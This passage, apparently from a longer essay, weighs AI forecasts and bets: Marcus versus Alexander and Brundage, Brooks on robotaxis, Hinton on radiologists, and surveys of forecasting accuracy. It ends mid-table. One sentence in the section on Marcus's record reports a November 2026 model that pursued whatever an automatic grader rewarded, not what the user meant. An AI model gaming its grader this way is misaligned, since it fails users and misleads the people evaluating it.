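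Leaked answers are a poor explanation for the progress on ARC-AGI-2. The annual contest uses tasks that ARC Prize keeps private, and the winning programs can run offline, so they have no way to look anything up or send the tasks to a company. The best score rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026, according to Faisal. The contestants surely practised on public tasks of the same kind, but their programs still had to work out rules they had not seen, which is the ability Chollet designed the test to measure, though only with small coloured grids.

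Live Science reports that ARC Prize itself cautions that mastering ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system is AGI, because the games are closed and deterministic. The same action in the same position always has the same result, nothing changes while the player thinks, and every game has a goal to find. A person starting a new job can't count on any of these conditions. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas as well as applying known ones.

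## Gary Marcus's predictions and bets about deep learning

Unlike Chollet, who revised his views as models mastered his tests, Gary Marcus took the latest results as support for his existing views. Marcus worked on language and the mind with the psychologist Steven Pinker before he turned to AI. His predictions are easier to check than those of most critics, because he has often named things that AI would not do by a certain date and offered to bet on it.

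### Variables and the edge of the training data

In his 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He wrote that networks need far more examples than people do, transfer little of what they learn to new problems, and have no natural way to represent nested structure, such as a clause within a clause. He also wrote that they struggle with inferences that a text leaves unstated, and that it is hard to see how they reach an answer or to give them knowledge people already have. In his view, they don't separate causes from correlations, they rely on the world staying stable, their answers can't be fully trusted, and they are hard to build into dependable products. Marcus still wanted to keep deep learning, but to treat it "not as a universal solvent, but simply as one tool among many".

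Several of these limits rest on an argument he had made since the 1990s. Suppose a small network learns to copy four-digit binary numbers from examples that are all even, so the last digit is always 0. Given 1111, a person who has worked out the rule answers 1111, but the network outputs 1110. Training changes a weight in proportion to the signal passing through it, and the last input has only ever sent a 0, so its weights have never changed. The output unit for that digit has also learned to produce 0 every time. Marcus concluded that the network interpolates between its examples, whereas a person uses a rule with a variable ("the output is x, whatever x is"). He thought machines would need symbols like x too.

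The network fails because each digit has its own weights. If it applied the same weights to every digit, as LLMs do with every token, anything it learned about copying the first three would also apply to the fourth. The word "interpolates" is also imprecise. In 2021 Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued that images have so many dimensions that a new one almost never lies between the training images in the strict geometric sense, yet networks recognise new images well. Marcus's claim must therefore be that networks fail on problems sufficiently unlike their training examples, which is hard to test until someone specifies how different the problems must be.

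His best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, appeared in *Nautilus* in March 2022. Marcus argued that scaling laws measure how well a model predicts text, not how well it understands, and that they might not hold for ever. He recommended combining neural networks with symbolic methods, and pointed to a 2021 contest in the computer game NetHack, in which hand-written programs had easily beaten neural networks. ChatGPT came out later that year, and people have brought up the essay's title ever since.

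Marcus explained in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* that "a wall" mostly meant compositionality, the ability to understand or build a whole from its parts. "A red cube on a blue cube" and "a blue cube on a red cube" contain the same words but describe different scenes, and the image generators of 2022 often confused them. He traced the argument to a critique of neural networks that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn published in 1988.

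### Failures that went away

In 2020 Marcus published a list of prompts that GPT-2 had failed. One was about what follows if everyone in Springfield loves Susan and Peter lives in Springfield. A reader later pointed out in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that current models handle all his examples. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes that blog, had expected this. In *My Bet*, he described a cycle in which a company shows off a new model, somebody, "usually Gary Marcus", finds trivial tasks that it fails and says they require true intelligence, and then a later model does them.

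In a reply that Alexander quotes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus agreed that a correct answer had become more likely for any given example, but he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. He offered to bet that he could break GPT-4 within a day of getting access to it, and Alexander declined.

Both men could have been right, because Alexander was predicting how a model would do on a fixed list of prompts and Marcus was predicting what a critic would find by searching for failures. A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand has a 99 per cent chance of passing ten prompts fixed in advance, but a critic who tries 3,000 prompts has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure.

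Marcus published seven predictions about GPT-4 on Christmas Day 2022, less than three months before its release. They are his most useful forecasts to score because he could not have chosen them to fit the model. The table lists five of them and three other forecasts he offered to bet on.

| Forecast | Made | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 will make silly errors that are hard to foresee | December 2022 | Right |
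| GPT-4 will solve many old test items but stumble on longer, more complex reasoning | December 2022 | Right |
| GPT-4 will often state falsehoods fluently | December 2022 | Right |
| Developers will not be able to connect GPT-4's output reliably to other programs | December 2022 | Mostly wrong |
| AGI will need explicit tools for reasoning and planning as well as LLMs | December 2022 | Open, but leading systems now use tools |
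| No AI will be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025 | April 2024 | Right |
| AI will manage at most two of five listed feats in 2029 | May 2022 | Open |
| AI will manage fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027 | December 2024 | Open |

The first three predictions were, in effect, that GPT-4 would share GPT-3's faults. This was a safe guess, though many people in the industry expected more. The fourth was bolder. Marcus thought that the model could not reliably turn a virtual assistant user's requests into instructions for other software. Within months developers had connected GPT-4 to search engines and code interpreters, and LLMs that operate other programs are now ordinary products. They still make mistakes, so Marcus can partly defend his prediction by pointing to the word "reliably".

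### A raven with a key in its mouth

The dispute over compositionality led to a bet that did not involve Marcus. In 2022 Alexander asked DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, all on a green table. The pictures looked roughly right, but the objects were arranged incorrectly. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most such errors. A reader called Vitor replied that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general intelligence.

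They bet $100 on five scenes. According to Surge AI, a data-labelling company that later judged the results, a model had to draw at least three of them correctly, and each could take up to ten tries. Alexander had until June 2025. The scenes were:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail
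- an astronaut holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

Alexander declared victory that September in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He had used Google's Imagen, which would not draw people, so he replaced the people with robots. Surge AI's evaluators did not think the pictures were good enough, and Alexander withdrew the claim and apologised. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90 per cent, but no model won in 2023. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Edwin Chen of Surge AI reported that DALL-E 3 drew the cat correctly in nine tries out of ten but failed on the key, the bell and the lipstick.

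By the end of 2024, an informal test, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, had found that Google's newer model drew four of the five scenes and failed only on the raven. GPT-4o met the bet's terms in 2025, and Alexander (2025) announced the result in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had, without consulting him, altered the terms slightly, claimed victory, retracted the claim, apologised and then claimed victory again. Alexander admitted in *Open Thread 390* that this was bad behaviour. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the specifics but denied that compositionality had been solved. He also suggested that the five prompts, public for three years, might have contaminated the training data. Alexander replied that GPT-4o could draw new scenes of about the same difficulty.

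That reply deals with contamination but not with Marcus's main objection, because the terms of the bet did not require much reliability. A model that draws a scene correctly only 7 per cent of the time has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. However, Vitor had said the problem was as hard as AGI, and few people think GPT-4o was AGI. Marcus had said only that AGI was impossible without compositionality, which may still be true.

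### The tests for 2027 and 2029

In May 2022 Elon Musk wrote that he expected AGI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus (2022) predicted that AI in 2029 would still be unable to follow a film, answer questions about a novel that go beyond the literal text, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description, or translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. He offered Musk a $100,000 bet, which Musk would win if AI managed three of the five. Other people raised the stake, and Marcus and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa repeated the challenge in a *Fortune* article, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (2022).

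In April 2024, Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus describes offering to bet him $1 million, which another investor raised to $10 million, but Musk didn't take the bet. Musk's latest forecast, from August 2026, is that AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) says he offered to bet another $1 million and again got no reply.

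Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier after six years there, did accept a bet. He and Marcus set out the terms on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At these odds, Brundage should accept only if he thinks his chance of winning is above about 91 per cent. But both men will donate their sums whoever wins, so the result decides only which charities receive the money.

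| Level | Task | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new mainstream film | Know when to laugh, explain the characters' motives, and invent nothing |
| Ordinary adults | Read a new mainstream novel | Reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text |
| Ordinary adults | Write short biographies and obituaries | *New York Times* length and quality, with no obvious hallucinations |
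| Ordinary adults | Learn almost any new video game | Master the basics within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs | Invent no cases |
| Experts | Write more than 10,000 lines of code | Reliably free of bugs, and not just existing libraries joined together |
| The most proficient people | Write books | Pulitzer standard, in fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help |
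| The most proficient people | Write screenplays | Oscar standard, with little or no human help |
| The most proficient people | Make scientific discoveries | Nobel standard, with little or no human help |
| The most proficient people | Translate proofs into checkable form | 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics |

A panel that both men approve will judge the bet, but the published terms don't name the judges. On 2 September 2026 Marcus put the number of tasks that AI had solved at "approximately zero". A day later, in his first comments on GPT-6 Astra, he wrote that no AI had succeeded at any of them as far as he knew. Marcus is a party to the bet, and his count doesn't quite apply its test. The judges must decide whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing power and ten weeks of one person's work, so a task can count even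 if nobody has built a system for it.

The video-game task looks closest to being met. Astra did well on the small grid games of ARC-AGI-3, but the bet requires a system that can handle almost any game. The proof task is much stricter than it sounds, because a system that translates 95 per cent of papers correctly has a 36 per cent chance of getting all 20 right.

To win, Brundage needs AI to succeed at eight of the ten tasks, so it must match a Pulitzer-standard author, an Oscar-standard screenwriter or a Nobel-standard scientist. Marcus and Brundage agree that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Failure would be much weaker evidence against it, since people are generally intelligent and almost none of them win a Nobel Prize. The 2029 list is harder for Marcus to defend, because AI needs to achieve only three of the five tasks and none calls for prize-standard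 work. The Metaculus page gives a 97 per cent chance that at least three of his proposed achievements will happen before 2030.

### Did Astra vindicate symbolic AI?

Marcus wants neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. Simanaitis Says (2025) quotes him comparing it to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of the mind, with networks for fast, automatic recognition and symbols for slow, deliberate reasoning. He has long cited AlphaGo as an example because it combines neural networks with tree search, a conventional algorithm.

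His best recent evidence is an experiment at Tufts University, which he describes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. Researchers compared a hybrid with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, on a version of the Towers of Hanoi. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95 per cent of the time and the best of the other models 34 per cent. With four blocks, which none of the systems had trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78 per cent of the time and the others always failed. The hybrid also used far less energy. The result clearly favours symbolic methods, but on a puzzle that symbols can describe perfectly. The experiment does not test Dreyfus's objection, which was about situations that nobody can describe in that way.

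Astra seems at first to be a more impressive case. It played ARC-AGI-3 with the help of its own written notation, and Marcus took this as vindication. He deserves some credit, because he insisted that general intelligence needs explicit representations of this sort when many researchers thought them obsolete, and one of the most capable systems yet built appears to rely on them.

But researchers have mostly disagreed about whether symbolic reasoning has to be built into a machine from the start or whether a network can learn it, as Jacob Browning and LeCun put it in a 2022 essay. If Astra is a single network that learned to write and use its own notation, the result supports the view that networks can learn it. If OpenAI has added a separate symbolic reasoner, Marcus was right in the stronger sense that it has to be built in. OpenAI has not explained enough to settle this. Marcus wrote that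 little is known about how Astra works, called his comments very tentative, and said the key question was how robust its world models are.

Code interpreters are better evidence for Marcus's view, since code is symbolic. A reader's comment on his blog quotes his earlier claim that OpenAI had "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI", and he had predicted in December 2022 that LLMs would need explicit tools for reasoning. But the network still determines what program to write, which rule-based AI could never do.

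Whether "current approaches" succeeded therefore depends on which approach Marcus was criticising. In the Astral Codex Ten exchange, he apparently says his main claim in 2022 was that scaling training data alone would not solve hallucinations and reasoning. This holds up fairly well for reasoning, because the largest gains came after companies added reinforcement learning and tools. But the title of his essay was about deep learning, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of the same kind of network by the same kind of calculation. Similarly, in the image bet, GPT-4o generated pictures differently from DALL-E 2, but nobody gave it symbolic rules about ravens and keys.

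One reader of Astral Codex Ten reconciles Marcus's predictions with AI's later progress by saying that current AI systems are no longer LLMs. If so, LLMs failed and something else succeeded. But companies built these systems by steadily adding to LLMs, which most people would not expect after reading that deep learning had hit a wall.

### How long would a new paradigm take?

Marcus doesn't think AGI is impossible. At a summit in December 2025, he said LLMs would probably never deliver the promised revolution but that AGI could (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). Many people who agree with him about LLMs infer that AGI must be a long way off. Alexander disputes that inference in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He assumes for the sake of argument that LLMs can never be AGI, and asks how long the missing idea would take to arrive.

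His estimate uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In a common mathematical form, if the last great advance came a years ago, the chance of waiting more than another t years for the next one is

a / (a + t)

The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, dates from 2017, so a is 9. The chance of waiting more than nine years for the next idea of that size is 9/18, or a half. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, so there is a one in four chance that it arrives within three years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is a one in four chance of it arriving within about five years. He notes that people who think LLMs are enough to reach AGI expect it to take about that long.

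Alexander then argues that a new idea would spread quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power. There are also far more researchers now. He says that companies don't need a new paradigm as long as LLMs keep improving with scale, but that if progress stops, they will try all their existing proposals until one works.

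The argument rebuts the claim that "LLMs can't do it, so there is no hurry", but it is weaker as a forecast. The same formula gives a one-in-four chance that the wait will exceed 27 years. It also estimates only when the next big idea will come, and AGI might need a different idea, or several. Readers of the essay suggested continual learning as one candidate, citing an argument by the researcher Steven Byrnes. People keep learning throughout their lives, while companies normally fix a model's weights before release. Byrnes argues that a system trained by imitation can't be turned into a true continual learner. Other readers thought the companies had just not found continual learning worth the expense.

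Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes several researchers who left leading companies to work on alternatives to LLMs, including world models and neurosymbolic AI. Ilya Sutskever, who helped start the scaling era with AlexNet, told an interviewer that it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". But the article finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

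### The exchange in *Nature*

In early 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* that AGI already exists. They defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. They thought it unfair to demand perfection or universal expertise from a machine, since people make mistakes and no individual can do everything. Nor did they think a machine had to work as people do, because we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do. They thought current LLMs met that standard, including Turing's test.

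Marcus and two colleagues replied in the journal and published a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened the term. They note that chatbots have passed versions of the Turing test by exploiting gullible judges. They argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, including ones they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason abstractly.

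The pigeon example shows that passing one test is not enough. Chen and colleagues could accept that, since they rely on performance across many kinds of task, and a pigeon that could also write software and discuss Napoleon would be harder to dismiss. Quattrociocchi and colleagues have a better example in their own research on how people and LLMs rate the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was sparse or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while models tended to give confident verdicts. This is a real difference in ability, and it matters to anyone who relies on the answers. But the researchers found it by comparing behaviour in harder cases, so it doesn't support the claim that behaviour is the wrong thing to look at.

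Sceptics also cite economic evidence, such as a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. This does little to show what AI can do, because firms may be slow to adopt a capable system. Apart from that, the two sides mostly disagree about how reliable a system must be before its abilities count as general. Chen and colleagues compare a system's errors with people's, while Marcus wants the system to keep working when conditions change.

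### Where Marcus has been right

Marcus's best forecasts have been about reliability. He said in 2022 that larger models would go on inventing facts, and they have. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, he wrote in *GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* that a week without ridiculous errors would have impressed him, but users found them within hours. In *Promises are cheap*, he cites a database of court cases in which lawyers were caught relying on AI hallucinations, which grew from 112 cases to 914 in less than a year. The growth shows that the problem had not gone away. It doesn't mean that models invent cases more often, because it partly reflects more lawyers using LLMs and more judges checking.

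Marcus was also right to doubt some of the most confident optimists. He dismissed *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027, as "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that one of the scenario's creators has since moved the date back.

Newer models are unreliable in a different way. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a November 2026 review, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. He also found that it pursued whatever an automatic grader would reward, even when the user had meant something else. Marcus was wrong whenever he took a failure such as GPT-2's inability to work out whether Peter loves Susan, which its successors can do, as a sign that networks could not learn something. But he has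 been right for years that users would still have to check the answers.

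## Driverless cars, radiology and the record of dated forecasts

A driverless car has to be more reliable than a chatbot, because its passengers can't check each decision before the car acts on it. In the 2010s several companies expected to make cars reliable enough to drive themselves within a few years. Ford said in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in ride-hailing services by 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists twenty such predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true.

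### Rodney Brooks's dates

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. The table gives six of these predictions, with results mainly from his mid-2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

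| Event in the United States | Brooks's date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | Not before 2028 | One company operates in 15 markets |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in their area | Not before 2032 | A close equivalent has run in San Francisco since 2024 |
| A major city bans human drivers from a large area | Between 2027 and 2031 | No American city has considered it |
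| Electric cars reach 30 per cent of sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5 per cent in 2025 |
| A robot gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | Not before 2028 | Brooks knows of no solid demonstration of even one task |
| A robot carries parcels from a van into a house, in regular use | Not before 2028 | Brooks knows of no plausible demonstration |

These forecasts look good beside the executives', but a forecast of "not before 2028" is wrong only if the event happens sooner. A critic who sets every date far enough ahead will therefore score well without knowing much. Brooks took a bigger risk when he also gave a latest date, as he did for the ban on human drivers, and he now expects that forecast to be wrong. He also says he was far too optimistic about robots for the elderly, because he had expected governments to fund the basic research.

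Brooks's forecast about taxis that pick up anywhere was wrong in the other direction. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this" eight years before his date. He doesn't count it as a miss, because people help the cars. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and Waymo pays gig workers about $20 for tasks such as closing a door a passenger left open.

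He is right that companies had promised cars that needed no such help. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars sent more requests for confirmation than its staff could handle. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian-language summary of an investigation by the magazine *Fast Company*, says the cars stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times that day. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

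But the cars seem to need less help than Brooks thought. He wrote that remote staff were believed to step in every few miles. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analysed figures from California's regulator, which recorded 161,824 stops for remote help in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. The count may leave out advice to cars that kept moving.

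Brooks has also been inconsistent. In mid-2026 he relaxed his rule for the 50-city forecast and let taxis with remote help count, saying the world had changed since 2018. He was still confident that even these would not reach 50 cities before 2028. But if taxis with remote help count for that forecast, they should also count for the one about picking up anywhere, which was then too pessimistic by eight years. He also judges himself generously on LLMs. He had predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he says LLMs fulfilled this, even though they are deep neural networks.

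At the start of 2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla was not on a path to a real taxi service, and that its planned car without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports that the public could ride in this car in Austin from September and in Dallas from 19 November. Musk's forecasts, by contrast, were too optimistic. In October 2025 he promised 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year, but city officials counted roughly 50 in June 2026, according to Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026).

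### Robotaxi service in 2026

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Brooks had expected it to reach ten cities by the end of 2026, but Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that it was in 14 by September. Waymo would still have to more than triple its 15 markets during 2027 to prove his 50-city forecast wrong.

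Tesla is much smaller than Waymo, but it is growing. In November it had 1,507 vehicles on the Texas register of driverless cars and Waymo had 1,321, though Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) warns that a registered car may not be carrying passengers. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, reports over 200 million miles for Waymo and notes that Tesla's 10 million may include miles with a human supervisor. Outside the United States, Baidu and Pony.ai run services in several Chinese cities and WeRide runs one in Abu Dhabi, according to Jacobs in *The global robotaxi rollout is accelerating faster than expected*.

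Waymo has more than 4,000 cars but does not yet make a profit. In California, 47.9 per cent of the miles its cars drove in the third quarter had no passenger aboard. The rate of remote help per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. Brooks expects that rate to determine whether robotaxis become profitable. Collisions, which the regulator counts even when the contact is minor, fell to 6.0 per million miles.

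In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways. Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, quotes a state official saying the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets.

The doubters of 2017 were right to question the forecast dates and to expect that unusual situations would be the hard part, but those who concluded that driverless taxis would never carry the public were wrong.

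### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop backpropagation and AlexNet, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to Inside Story, he said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. He compared a radiologist to a cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down.

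The ten years are now over, and radiologists are doing well. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55 per cent more than in 2016. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 that year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a government projection that radiology employment will grow 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations.

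Hospitals did adopt AI in the meantime. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised over 900 AI devices for radiology, more than for any other specialty. Most do one narrow job, such as flagging a possible stroke so that a radiologist looks at that scan first.

The employment figures refute Hinton's conclusion about jobs, but they don't test the claim about what AI could do on which he based it. Suppose radiologists spend half their time reading images, and a program takes over all of that work. The same number of radiologists could then handle twice as many patients, and if doctors order twice as many scans, nobody loses a job. Demand for scans has been rising, partly because the population is ageing. A hospital might also keep its radiologists because the law or its insurers require a doctor to sign each report, however good the program is.

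The economist Joshua Gans heard Hinton's talk and found the argument compelling. But when he and his colleagues later discussed it in their book *Prediction Machines*, they listed five tasks that people would still do, at least for some time. The list, which Gans quotes in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, includes choosing which image to take, using images during an operation, and overruling the machine when a doctor knows something it doesn't. They did not assume that radiologists would do these tasks. Their forecast has held up better than Hinton's because they considered the different tasks in a radiologist's work.

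Hinton has accepted part of the criticism. In a 2025 email to the *New York Times*, quoted in a reposted article, he said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and he now expected AI and radiologists to read most images together.

AI has reduced the number of radiologists needed at iKang, a Chinese company with more than 150 clinics for preventive check-ups (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026, *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One*). iKang interprets seven to eight million images a year and gave the first reading of each one to AI. Check-ups suit this arrangement because they produce huge numbers of similar images, whereas a hospital radiologist also has to deal with emergencies and discuss difficult cases with surgeons. The Mayo Clinic's figures therefore don't show that radiologists'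 jobs are safe everywhere.

A doctor writing in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose careers other than radiology because of mistaken predictions like Hinton's. They missed out on well-paid jobs in a growing profession, and patients may have had to wait longer for scans.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Collecting every forecast one can find and judging them as a group is fairer than picking famous failures, which can make either optimists or sceptics look foolish. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had gathered by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. In 95 of them, the forecaster gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

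The forecasters had expressed these dates in different ways, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance, and the median for a group of experts. Some forecasts were for AI slightly below or above human level, and he used those dates unchanged. He also marked each forecaster as an expert or a non-expert. Armstrong made all these judgements alone, but he and Sotala published the data and invited readers to make their own.

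The experts' dates for human-level AI often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34 per cent) put it between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39 per cent). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and a graph of how far ahead they had placed human-level AI resembled the graphs for experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise made no visible difference to these forecasts.

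They also tested a popular theory that AI researchers predict success just in time to save themselves from death, and it failed. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

These results fit the joke that AI is always twenty years away, but only partly. About two thirds of the experts gave some other answer. And a person who says "twenty years" every year isn't necessarily being foolish. Suppose she thinks the missing discovery has a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it hasn't arrived after twenty years is

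0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.5

so twenty years is her honest median, and if nothing happens this year it will be her median again next year. She should become suspicious eventually, because at that rate the chance of waiting sixty years in vain is only about one in eight.

The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than Armstrong and Sotala suggest. Only predictions whose dates had passed could have failed by 2012, so the failed group contains mostly old predictions and short-range ones. Someone who said in 2000 that AI was twenty years away could not yet have been proved wrong. Fifteen cases are also too few to show that two graphs have the same shape.

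Their explanation for the poor performance is more persuasive. People become good at forecasting when they make many similar predictions and quickly find out which were wrong, as weather forecasters do. Somebody who predicts when human-level AI will arrive is forecasting a machine that has never existed, and may wait decades to learn whether the forecast was right. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish work that needs only effort and money, which managers can schedule fairly well, from work that needs a new idea. Many forecasters extrapolated the speed of computers without showing that faster computers would be enough.

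### Forecasts with a result

Since about 2022, researchers have asked forecasters about events that might happen within one to three years, so that they can score the answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests. One question asked whether an AI system would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems.

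A single surprise proves little, since an event with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about one time in 43. But both groups also underestimated scores on three other benchmarks, and the superforecasters were further off than the experts. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, such as cheap hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would do in 2025. The respondents, recruited mainly through social media and an AI newsletter, were far from typical. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The starting scores in the table include o3's results where available.

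| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple office tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
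| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were very accurate on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Some expected companies not to publish high Cybench scores, because these would suggest that their models were good at hacking. Faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified may explain part of the error on that benchmark. Epoch AI doubted that these problems had held scores down, but OpenAI's later audit found enough of them that even a perfect programmer might have scored only about 84 per cent, less than the median forecast.

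Revenue was the biggest surprise. The starting figure was out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even so, many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. They overestimated the rise in public concern, expecting it to more than quadruple when it rose by about 40 per cent. They also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological and chemical risks to "high", which it did.

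People who expected human-level machines before 2030 did no better on these questions than people who expected them later. This limits what we can infer from a good record over one year. Two forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because one of them thinks the benchmarks leave out most of what matters.

#### Ajeya Cotra's ten tasks

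Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third in that survey, made ten predictions for 2026. In each of five fields, she named one task she thought AI had about an 80 per cent chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one she gave about a 20 per cent chance. She scored the predictions on 13 August in a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
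|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2*: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
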